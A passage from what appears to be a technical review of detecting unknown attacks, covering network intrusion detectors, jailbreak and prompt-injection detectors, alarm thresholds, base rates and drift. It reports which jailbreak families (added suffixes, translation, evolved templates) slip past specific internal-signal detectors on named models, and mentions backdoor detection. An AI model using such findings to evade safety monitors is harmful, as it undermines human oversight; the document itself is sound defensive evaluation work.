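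Suitable outliers can also be hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that outlier exposure uses a large, varied collection, such as text from the web, to stand in for whatever may turn up later. The paper's intended applications include detecting faulty industrial machines by sound, where examples are scarce because faults are rare. The contrastive methods in the previous section use known attacks as outliers, and they too depend on new attacks differing from harmless traffic in similar ways to the known ones.

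An ensemble check scores the same input with several models and flags it if their answers differ. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so the models come to agree as familiar examples accumulate, even on inputs that are still unlike the training data. In their experiment, which estimated uncertainty only in the last layer of a network, detection did get worse with more training data. Their argument is less convincing for networks trained separately from different starting points, because no number of familiar examples determines what a model does on unfamiliar inputs. Zaro's random forests, for example, differed widely from one random seed to another in how many port scans they caught. Disagreement can therefore be informative, but agreement is weak evidence that an input is familiar, because models of the same form may extrapolate in the same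 way.

Adding a class for "anything else" is the most direct way to address the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This approach works only if the examples represent the foreign inputs that will arrive, and a defender can't ensure that for unknown attacks.

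Larger models and more data help, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, using the highest class probability as the check gave a miss rate of 77% with ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 56% with a very large model pretrained on images from across the internet. Even with the large model's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. Pretraining that included the supposedly foreign classes improved detection sharply, which is useful in practice, but it did so by making those classes less foreign to the model.

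### Results that favour the scores

Defenders of these methods can point to good results on many benchmarks. These benchmarks usually separate "near" unfamiliar data, such as similar classes, from "far" data, such as textures. *AOE* (2026) lists results for the simplest score, the highest class probability. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, this score reached an AUROC of 88.0% on near datasets and 90.7% on far ones. With CIFAR-100, it reached 80.3% on near datasets and 77.8% on far ones.

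More recent methods do better, especially on far data. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a model that accepts both images and text and reports an average AUROC of 99.56% in its main tests on far data. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached 96.7% on Textures but 84.2% on NINCO, a near dataset that its creators checked by hand for familiar images.

Simple corrections can also improve older scores. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance depended heavily on the length of the feature vector. Images that produced short vectors, such as plain black images, could be scored as familiar. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance solved much of the problem. Across 44 ImageNet models and five foreign datasets, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Using the highest class probability as the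 score gave an average miss rate of 52.7%. The best model had a miss rate of 17.7%.

Li and colleagues accept that the scores sometimes work, but argue that success depends on whether the network happens to have learned features that distinguish the foreign data, which nobody can check in advance. The benchmark results are compatible with this, since detection is much better when the foreign data differ from the training data in many ways.

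An unknown attack on a company's own network is probably closer to near data, because it comes from the same machines, through the same recording software, and only the behaviour is new. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied image classifiers with training data from a single narrow domain, such as tissue samples or satellite pictures. Features shared by all the training images don't help to separate the classes, so training tends to discard them, even though they would help to detect images from other domains. DINOv2, a model pretrained on many kinds of image, had the opposite weakness, with a miss rate of 1% for images from other domains but 81% for unseen classes within the same domain. Training the narrow classifiers to retain some of DINOv2's information reduced their miss rates for other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points with three distance-based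 scores.

A check can also be useful without identifying inputs unlike the training data, if it identifies the detector's mistakes. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) compared these two abilities in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images with rulers or annotations.

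| Check | AUROC for unfamiliar images | AUROC for wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 49–56% | 62–66% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 73–77% | 52–62% |

Confidence was a poor indicator of rulers and annotations, and editing them out of the images showed that they could even raise it. But it was better than distance at identifying wrong diagnoses. Applying both checks in sequence rejected more cases, but the remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer unfamiliar images remained. Distance and confidence are therefore worth using together, even though Li and colleagues found that the combination doesn't consistently improve the detection of foreign inputs.

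### Why generative models can rate foreign data as likely

Generative models can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, although they don't depend on features chosen for classification and so may seem to avoid Li and colleagues' objection. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper proves that, for one type of model, this would happen whatever values training gave the parameters. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics instead of what the pictures showed. House-number photographs are smoother than those in CIFAR-10, so their pixel values lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is higher.

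An input can have high density without being typical. If 100 independent features each follow a standard bell curve, the density is highest where all of them are 0. But almost every real example lies about √100 = 10 units from that point, where the density is lower by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. An input of all zeros would therefore get the best possible score, although nothing in the training data looks like it. One could instead flag inputs at an unusual distance from zero, but Li and colleagues point out that this choice is also arbitrary. A check that used the average of the 100 values, for instance, would miss the all-zero input, because that average is close to 0 for typical examples too.

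A model of familiar data also supplies only the denominator of the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), which determines whether an input is more likely to be foreign. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model with the correct centre for the familiar data separates the two with an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, reaches 0.92 because it treats larger values as less likely and the foreign values tend to be larger.

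They found the same conflict in real features. They modelled a network's ImageNet features with one Gaussian distribution per class, then deliberately made the shape of those distributions less accurate. The model fitted familiar images worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet also failed badly at detecting images from Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately without training on them. Autoencoder-based detectors that rely on reconstruction error could fail in the same way.

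Density also depends on how the input is encoded. Suppose connection durations are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 millisecond to 1,000 seconds. If the model receives the logarithm of the duration, every value in that range has the same density. If it receives the duration in seconds, the density is proportional to 1/duration, so a 1-millisecond connection has a million times the density of a 1,000-second one. Even if both models are perfectly accurate, only the second would flag long connections.

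Re-encoding the inputs can change which ones have the lowest density. If y is a re-encoding of x, the rule for changing variables gives p(y) = p(x)·|dx/dy|, and the last factor can vary from one input to another. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, conclude that using density to find anomalies relies on strong assumptions that people rarely state. The ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x) doesn't have this problem, because re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, but it requires a model of the foreign data. Mahalanobis distance stays the same when units change, but taking logarithms, a common step in preparing network data, can change it.

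### Six techniques on network intrusions

Most of this evidence comes from images. In *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, Corsini and Yang (2023) tested six OOD techniques on network flows from IDS2018, a larger successor to CIC-IDS2017. They trained a neural network on harmless traffic and three kinds of attack, then measured how many flows from other attacks each technique flagged as unfamiliar. They repeated this with three different sets of training attacks. Each technique's threshold was meant to flag 5% of familiar traffic.

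Besides the highest class probability and the Mahalanobis distance, they tested four other scores. One measures how much the network's answers vary over repeated runs with random parts switched off. ODIN softens the class probabilities and shifts each input slightly towards its predicted class before measuring confidence. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the 25th closest training example in the predicted class, and the silhouette score compares the distances to the class centres.

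| Technique | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 34% | 65% | 61% |
| Variation with parts switched off | 48% | 65% | 67% |
| ODIN | 21% | 51% | 58% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21% | 32% | 33% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84% | 60% | 65% |
| Silhouette | 10% | 25% | 18% |

The totals are for standard training, and they combine attacks with very different results. With the first training set, the highest class probability flagged no botnet flows, while the nearest-neighbour score flagged 97%. For a slow denial-of-service attack on web servers, the nearest-neighbour score flagged 1% of flows and ODIN flagged 100%. The network may still classify an unflagged flow as one of the attacks it was trained on, so an unflagged flow isn't necessarily a missed attack.

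ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance did poorly even though Corsini and Yang had tuned them on additional attacks. Both methods used the same kind of nudge to the input, which Corsini and Yang suspect suits pixels better than flow features, since these mix whole numbers with quantities with no upper limit. The methods may also have done poorly because the network compressed each flow into two learned numbers for plotting. This didn't reduce accuracy on known attacks, but it may have removed information that would have revealed new ones.

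Separate labels for the known attacks also helped, because a network trained to distinguish attacks retains more information about them. When Corsini and Yang merged the attacks in the first training set into one "malicious" class, the highest class probability flagged 9% of unknown attack flows, down from 34%, and the nearest-neighbour score flagged 73%, down from 84%.

They then combined all six techniques, each applied to two versions of the network, and treated a flow as unfamiliar if any of the twelve checks flagged it. This caught 93 to 99% of unknown attack flows, including some from CIC-IDS2017, but it also flagged up to 36% of harmless traffic. A smaller combination of class probability, nearest neighbours and ODIN caught 92 to 97% with about half as many false alarms, still enough to overwhelm most analysts.

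Attacks from CIC-IDS2017 were the easiest to flag, including kinds that the model had trained on in the newer dataset. But the checks also rejected more than 70% of the harmless traffic from CIC-IDS2017, so they were probably reacting to the change of computer network more than to the attacks. *NetMamba+* (2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.98 for its traffic classifier on unknown applications, attacks and malware, but the same doubt applies because all the familiar traffic came from one dataset and each unfamiliar category came from another.

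### Why a new attack may not look foreign

A new class of image usually brings new shapes or textures, but a new attack consists of packets like any other traffic, and a flow record reduces them to counts, sizes and times. Corsini and Yang point out that a new attack need not noticeably change the distribution of these measurements. An OOD check can't detect an attack whose measurements resemble those of harmless flows.

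Corsini and Yang had this problem with infiltration, in which an intruder operates from inside the network. Neither their classifier nor the OOD techniques detected it well with the 20 features they used, so they left it out of the evaluation, and the detection rates above do not include it.

A defender who adds a check to a network detector should probably start with nearest-neighbour distance and class confidence, since these did best in Corsini and Yang's tests and often caught different attacks. Measuring distance in the original features as well as the learned ones can help, because the detector may have discarded something important. An analyst should be able to see which check flagged an input, because low confidence often means the input falls between known classes, while a large distance means the training data contain little like it.

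## Setting the alarm threshold

Known attacks tend to score far above any sensible threshold, while unknown attacks often score close to it, so small changes in the threshold can determine whether a detector catches them. The threshold has to be high because harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks. Defenders have to recheck it whenever the harmless inputs change.

### From a budget to a threshold

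The usual procedure requires only harmless inputs. The defender chooses a false-positive budget, the share of harmless inputs that may raise an alarm, and scores a calibration set of harmless inputs that the model did not train on. The threshold is the score that only the budgeted share of them exceed. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this as

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C}),

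where α is the budget, C is the calibration set, s(x) is the score of input x, and Q₁₋α is the value below which a share 1 − α of the scores fall. The defender then runs the detector on fresh traffic and measures the realised false-positive rate, which may differ from the budget.

Some of the difference is chance, because only the highest-scoring calibration inputs determine the threshold. If k calibration inputs score above the threshold, the true rate typically differs from the budget by a fraction of about 1/√k. Zaro's calibration set had 200 flows above the threshold, so the typical error is 7%, and a budget of 1% should produce a rate between roughly 0.93% and 1.07%. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, only ten are above the threshold and the typical error is 32%. Achieving a typical error of 10% with a budget of 0.01% would require a million harmless calibration inputs.

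The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on their consequences. A false alarm from a network detector takes up an analyst's time, while one from a prompt detector that blocks automatically means a legitimate request is refused. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set thresholds for several of Anthropic's jailbreak detectors so that they flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. In a trial on Anthropic's own traffic, their final system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

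In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for Google's detectors of cyberattack requests by minimising a weighted sum of the false-positive rate and the share of attacks missed, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary requests. This method doesn't fix the false-positive rate in advance, so measuring it afterwards is even more important.

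### Why a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

An unknown attack is often unusual enough to score above most harmless inputs, but not above the most unusual ones. When Zaro left port scans out of training, for example, XGBoost ranked them well (AUROC 0.949) but caught only 10% of them at a 1% budget.

Suppose every attack in a family scores above 95% of harmless inputs and below the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95. At any budget below 5%, the detector catches none of these attacks, and at any budget above 5%, it catches all of them. In general, a detector with detection rate D at false-positive rate α can have an AUROC as high as

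1 − α(1 − D).

With α = 1% and D = 0, this is 0.99. A detector can therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch no attacks when it is allowed to flag only 1% of harmless inputs, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag a large share of those inputs.

Summary measures that use a threshold can be just as misleading. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* reports a test on botnet and infiltration flows. The models caught no attacks but still had a weighted F1 above 0.97, because this measure weights each class by its size and 99.9% of the flows were harmless.

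Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found a similar gap for malicious prompts. Two fine-tuned language models had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87 on datasets they had not trained on, but caught only 34% and 44% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Even these figures are optimistic, because the thresholds came from the test data. The validation data contained only 41 harmless prompts, too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. On a test whose harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, an off-the-shelf detector caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% at a 5% rate.

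### How many alarms are real

Suppose a network produces one million events a day and 100 of them are attacks. The detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 76%, the average for Zaro's random forest on families left out of training. The 999,900 harmless events produce 9,999 false alarms, and the attacks produce 76 true ones. Only 0.75% of the 10,075 alarms are real.

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of events that are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate, then

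share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the number of false alarms must match the 76 true ones, which requires F = 76/999,900, or about 0.008%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
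|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 76 | 0.75% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 76 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 76 | 43% |
| 0.0076% | 76 | 76 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 76 | 88% |

The lower rows are too favourable, because a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. If the detection rate fell to 20%, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.002% for half the alarms to be real.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduced this argument to the field. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore the base rate, which is how common attacks are. Axelsson's example is a small installation with one million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving ten records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion record, and 58% if it caught 70% of them.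 Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

Events that raise no alarm are almost always harmless, but mainly because attacks are rare. In the example with 100 attacks, 99.998% of the events that raise no alarm are harmless, and the figure would still be 99.99% if the detector never raised an alarm.

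The severity of the problem depends on what counts as an event. A password-guessing attack may produce thousands of flows, and one alarm may be enough to reveal it. Axelsson acknowledged that treating an attack as a single event is less realistic for anomaly detectors that look for stolen identities. If software groups related alarms into incidents, a defender should do the calculation for incidents, because analysts read incidents.

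A second check can also help, because attacks are much more common among flagged events (1 in 133 in the example) than among all events (1 in 10,000). If a second check dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept every true one, 100 false and 76 true alarms would remain. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. One of Cunningham and colleagues' designs screens all conversations with a model that uses little compute and passes about 10% to a more accurate one. The first model can have a high false-positive rate because its false alarms only use some extra computing time.

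### When harmless inputs change

A threshold keeps false positives within the allowed rate only while harmless inputs resemble the calibration set. Zaro measured a false-positive rate of 1.4 to 1.6% on later traffic, which is a mild case of drift but too large for sampling error to explain.

In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found much larger errors in phishing detectors. They trained classifiers on older public emails, set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, and applied them to a newer collection. The actual false-positive rate was 20.2 to 22.9%. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. Even a threshold above the score of every legitimate email in the calibration set produced a false-positive rate of at least 8.9%. The thresholds were the main problem, since the classifiers still ranked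 the new emails well, with AUROCs of about 0.98.

The cause was the change in legitimate mail. When only the phishing changed, from human-written to AI-written, no detector's false-positive rate exceeded 1.2%. The rates also depended heavily on the source of the older mail. Two standard classifiers had realised false-positive rates of 9 and 11% with legitimate mail from a broad collection, compared with 72 and 94% with mail from a single academic mailing list.

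Changes in the task or length of a prompt can have the same effect. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave, by measuring how often the model accepts words proposed by a smaller one, and treats a low acceptance rate as suspicious. But on clean prompts the average rate was 0.83 for mathematics problems and 0.68 for summaries, so a threshold that suits mathematics could flag ordinary summaries. Kramár and colleagues found that one common type of detector, trained on short prompts, raised too many alarms on long ones.

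The best remedy is to calibrate the threshold on recent harmless inputs from the place where the detector will run. Hakim and colleagues found that classifiers calibrated this way stayed close to their target false-alarm rate. For cases without labelled mail, they fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores of unlabelled mail and treated the lower one as legitimate. This reduced the excess false alarms but often left trained classifiers with false-alarm rates of 5% or more on the newest collection, though it worked better when the shift was between older collections.

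Their own detector scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing, so legitimate mail affects only the threshold. In the main test, the realised rate was 5.4% and the detector caught 86.4% of phishing. This design is less suitable for unknown attacks because an email unlike any known phishing gets a low score.

A defender can check for drift without labels. In the example with 100 attacks, 1.0075% of all events raise an alarm when the false-positive rate is 1%, so the share of traffic flagged is a close estimate of that rate. At stricter thresholds, true alarms make up more of the total, and the defender has to subtract those that analysts confirm. A sudden rise in alarms may also mean that an attack is under way, so someone should inspect a sample of them before raising the threshold. Automatic recalibration on recent traffic can hide such an attack. If 2% of the calibration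 data come from an unnoticed attack that scores above everything else, a 1% false-positive budget puts the threshold at the median of the attack's scores, and the detector misses half of the attack's events.

Statistical tests for changed data are less direct and also raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) applied several of them daily for 30 days to data that did not change. One, the population stability index, raised an alarm nearly every day when batches had fewer than 200 examples. Other tests were more stable. A standard correction for repeated testing reduced their false alarms but also made them less sensitive to real changes.

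### Detectors that read a model's internal signals

Tehabsim and colleagues studied drift and missed attacks together in four jailbreak detectors, which examine what happens inside a language model as it processes a prompt. They tested the detectors on four open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve families of published jailbreaks, including added suffixes, translation, persuasion and splitting a request into parts.

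Their main detector, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the language model, MTK orders the reference prompts by how close their internal representations are to that of the new prompt. It then computes the average rank of the k nearest harmless ones,

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k,

where m_j is the number of malicious reference prompts closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. With k = 3, r is 2 if the three nearest reference prompts are all harmless. If two malicious prompts are closer than any harmless one, the nearest harmless prompts rank third, fourth and fifth, and r is 4. An isolation forest, which scores a point by how easily random splits separate it from others, then flags prompts whose ranks across the layers differ from those of harmless prompts. MTK therefore measures unusualness, and a prompt with fewer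 malicious neighbours than normal can also get a high score.

Of the other three detectors, GradSafe compares the parameter changes that training on a prompt would cause with the changes for safe and unsafe examples. HiddenDetect looks for internal signs that the model is inclined to refuse. The last is a linear probe, a logistic regression fitted to the model's internal state.

Tehabsim and colleagues first set thresholds for a 5% false-positive budget using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's false-positive rate was 11.6% for Llama-3, 23.6% for Llama-2, 25.2% for Vicuna and 27.2% for Mistral. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly account for a rate of up to about 9%. The small sample does not explain MTK's excess, because equally small calibration sets of real users' prompts gave lower rates. One reason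 is that MTK's harmless reference prompts also include Dolly prompts, so other Dolly prompts look especially ordinary and the threshold ends up too low.

Setting thresholds on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but average detection over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the earlier detection had therefore depended on a false-positive rate far above the budget.

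The averages also hide large differences between families. Each cell shows MTK's AUROC, followed by its detection rate at the new threshold.

| Attack type | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added suffix | 0.942, 11% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 3% |
| Translation | 0.902, 3% | 0.975, 75% | 0.958, 69% | 0.866, 11% |
| Evolved templates | 0.969, 94% | 0.984, 96% | 0.925, 11% | 0.961, 74% |

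On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for suffix attacks but caught only 0.2% of them. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would give a detection rate of about 63% at a 5% false-positive rate. But the scores of one attack family can be tightly bunched. On Llama-2, detection of suffix attacks rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

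At a 1% budget, the highest average detection rate for any of the four detectors on any model was 41.6%, achieved by the linear probe on Llama-3, although the detectors' average AUROCs reached 0.962. MTK averaged between 12.5% and 36.9% detection.

A looser threshold can't fix every miss. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of only 0.090 for suffix attacks on Llama-3, so it usually scored them below harmless prompts. A much simpler check of how improbable a prompt's wording is caught all suffix attacks on three of the four models at a 1% budget. However, it caught an average of only 8.5 to 17.1% of attacks across all families, so it is useful mainly alongside other detectors.

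### Changing the reference examples

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested whether a defender could close a gap by adding examples of the missing attack. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with suffix attacks that did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. Each time, they refitted the detector and reset the 5% threshold. They averaged the results over three sets of reference prompts.

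| Model | Suffix attacks caught, control | Suffix attacks caught, suffix examples | Other families caught, control | Other families caught, suffix examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 36% | 32% | 42% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

The new examples greatly improved MTK's detection of suffix attacks on three models, but on two of them it caught fewer attacks from the other eleven families. On Mistral, detection of suffix attacks did not improve, and detection of the other families collapsed. A defender who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to retest detection of the old ones.

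Even accidental changes to the reference prompts can affect detection. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new reference prompts at random and kept everything else fixed, MTK's detection of suffix attacks on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100%. On Llama-2, three badly formatted entries in the malicious pool strongly affected the AUROC for suffix attacks. It was higher when a draw included more of them (rank correlation 0.83), and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered it.

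These results come from small, older models and from attackers who did not adapt to the detectors. Attackers who did would probably do better. The false-positive rates are imprecise at the strict budget, because a 1% rate on 500 test prompts is only five false alarms. But Zaro's results on network traffic and Akinrele and Gowda's on prompt injections also show that a detector can rank inputs well and still detect attacks poorly, so the finding does not depend on one type of detector.

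### What to report

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the realised false-positive rate on traffic like that in deployment, together with the detection rate for each attack family at a fixed false-positive budget. They prefer a budget of 1%, though the base-rate calculation shows that a busy network may need a much stricter one. AUROC is also worth reporting because it helps show whether a missed family needs a different threshold or a different detector. The number of inputs behind each rate matters too. One of the twelve jailbreak families contained only 19 prompts, so a single prompt changed its detection rate by more than 5 percentage points.

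A report should also give the spread over repeated draws of the training, reference and calibration data. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds on each model. The seed configured in MTK's public release ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. MTK caught every suffix attack on Mistral at a 5% budget with that seed, but the median detection rate over the 50 seeds was 30%.

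## Testing on kinds of attack left out of training

A high detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is evidence about unknown attacks only if the test attacks belong to families absent from the training data. A tester can remove a whole family from a labelled dataset, train the detector on the rest and measure how much of the missing family it catches. Detectors usually catch a smaller share of the held-out family than of familiar attacks. The gap depends on the detector, the family and, to a surprising extent, how the tester split the data.

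### How to run the test

Zaro's intrusion study is a good template. Zaro first sorted the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 into six families: denial of service, distributed denial of service, port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and attacks on web applications. Infiltration and Heartbleed had too few flows to test (36 and 11), so Zaro excluded them from the experiment altogether.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Of the 2.1 million usable flows, 18% were exact copies of another flow with the same label. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, a model can classify the second correctly just by memorizing the first.

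The tester then splits the harmless traffic and each family into training and test pools, and works through the families one at a time. For a family f, the tester trains a detector on harmless traffic and the other families, and computes

D_f = the share of test flows x from family f for which s_f(x) > τ_f,

where s_f is the score from the detector trained without f, and τ_f is the 99th percentile of that detector's scores on harmless flows set aside for this purpose. The threshold needs resetting each time because a retrained model distributes its scores differently, so the old threshold could give a false-positive rate of 0.2% or 5%.

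Attacks from the missing family must not influence the threshold or any other choice. A tester who tries ten models and keeps the one that catches the most attacks from the missing family has, in effect, used that family for training.

Finally, the tester repeats everything with several random seeds. With six families and five seeds, the tester retrains each detector 30 times. Zaro's main experiment, including the tests on altered attacks, ran in 76 minutes on one graphics card. The same procedure would take much longer for a detector built by fine-tuning a large language model.

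Duplicates are harder to find among prompts because two prompts can make the same request in different words. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, puts every paraphrase and disguised version of a prompt in the same split as the original. For one of its four datasets, *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) similarly keeps all prompts that share a goal in one split.

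### A family, a dataset or a later period

Testers can also leave out a whole dataset, or everything recorded after a certain date. These tests answer different questions.

| Left out | What mostly stays the same | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An attack family | The network, the recording software and the harmless inputs | The detector doesn't recognise this kind of attack |
| A dataset | Often the kinds of attack | The detector relied on peculiarities of its sources |
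| A later period | The network and most attack families | Attacks or harmless inputs have drifted |

Leaving a family of attacks out of training isolates the effect of an attack's novelty on detection. But the harmless inputs still come from the same source as in training, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would raise false alarms on those from another source.

Holding out a whole dataset changes many things at once, so a detector can fail even when the attacks are nominally the same. In *Detecting Novel Application Layer Cybervariants using Supervised Learning*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues trained four simple models on web traffic from CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on its 2018 successor. The two datasets share several denial-of-service tools, but models trained on a tool's 2017 traffic almost never recognised its 2018 traffic, except in the case of Slowloris.

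Testing on a later period is the closest of the three to a detector's actual use, provided the period is long enough. Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the latest 30%. They still caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of familiar attacks. This was a mild test, since the dataset covers only five days and the later flows often continue the same staged attack. The ten months of conversations in *Jailbreaks Over Time*, described earlier, were a harder test.

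Zaro combined these methods by splitting the data by date and leaving out one family at a time. Average detection of the left-out families was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with a random split, so the random split had made the results look slightly too good.

### The intrusion results, family by family

The table shows the share of attacks from each family that Zaro's four detectors caught when that family was left out of training. The results are averaged over five seeds, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families included in training.

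| Family left out | Test flows | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
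| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

One easy family, distributed denial of service, accounts for most of the neural networks' averages. Without it, the convolutional network's average falls to 11% and the transformer's to 7%. Weighting each family by its number of test flows raises XGBoost's average from 40.2% to 70.0%, because the two denial-of-service families then dominate. Neither XGBoost average is much use to a defender concerned mainly with password guessing.

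The averages also hide large differences between seeds. The transformer's figure for botnet traffic, 17.6%, averages one run that caught 88.2% and four that caught nothing. A conventional 95% confidence interval around that average runs from −31% to 67%, which suggests that the individual results are more informative than their mean. The random forest's results for port scans, described earlier, were similarly split. The seed changed both the sample of training flows and the model's starting state, so these results don't show which of the two caused the differences.

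The two tree models ranked attacks from the families left out of training about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.963 and 0.966, but one caught nearly twice as many attacks as the other.

### Anomaly detectors and low-confidence rejection

The missing families may simply have been hard to detect with these features. Zaro tested this with two anomaly detectors, to which every family was new. At the same 1% target, an isolation forest caught 10.5% of attacks on average and an autoencoder caught 4.6%. Their average AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.90, so most attacks were unusual, but not more unusual than the strangest 1% of harmless traffic.

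The isolation forest's average comes almost entirely from port scans. It caught 61.0% of them, more than any of the four main detectors did, but at most 2% of any other attack family. It caught none of the distributed denial-of-service flows, which all four main detectors caught easily. The anomaly detectors were worse overall, but the isolation forest could still be a useful addition for detecting port scans.

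Zaro also tested rejection by low confidence. A random forest and an XGBoost model learned to classify each flow as harmless or as one of the known attack families. They raised an alarm if they predicted an attack, or if they predicted harmless with low confidence. The random forest's average detection fell from 76.2% to 67.0%, while XGBoost's rose from 40.2% to 52.7%. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from one of the six families, botnet traffic, where detection rose from 20.6% to 89.9%.

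Scoring each flow by one minus the probability of the harmless class gave exactly the same detection rates as the rejection rule in every run, so the changes came from training with a separate label for each family, not from the rule. Corsini and Yang found that separate labels helped their network flag unknown attacks, but Zaro's results suggest that they don't help reliably.

### Why altered known attacks are a poor substitute

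Real examples of new attacks are scarce, so some researchers test on altered copies of known ones. Zaro's detectors caught at least 90.9% of modestly altered attacks, but that figure overestimates their detection of attack families left out of training by 24 to 72 percentage points, depending on the detector.

Results on altered copies also did not reliably show which detector was better. The random forest and XGBoost each caught 99.7% of the altered copies, but the random forest caught 76.2% of the missing families and XGBoost caught 40.2%. The transformer did better than the convolutional network on altered copies and slightly worse on missing families. The tree models did better than the neural networks on both tests. Across all four detectors, the rank correlation between the tests was 0.60, and a random ordering would give a correlation at least that high about one time in five.

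To check whether the alterations were too weak to be a fair test of the tree models, Zaro ran an exact search on up to 200 flows per family and seed. The search proved that for at least 99.8% of these flows, no alteration within the permitted limits would have avoided an alarm, so the tree models are stable around known attacks. Zaro had no such proof for the neural networks, and a better search might have lowered their figures.

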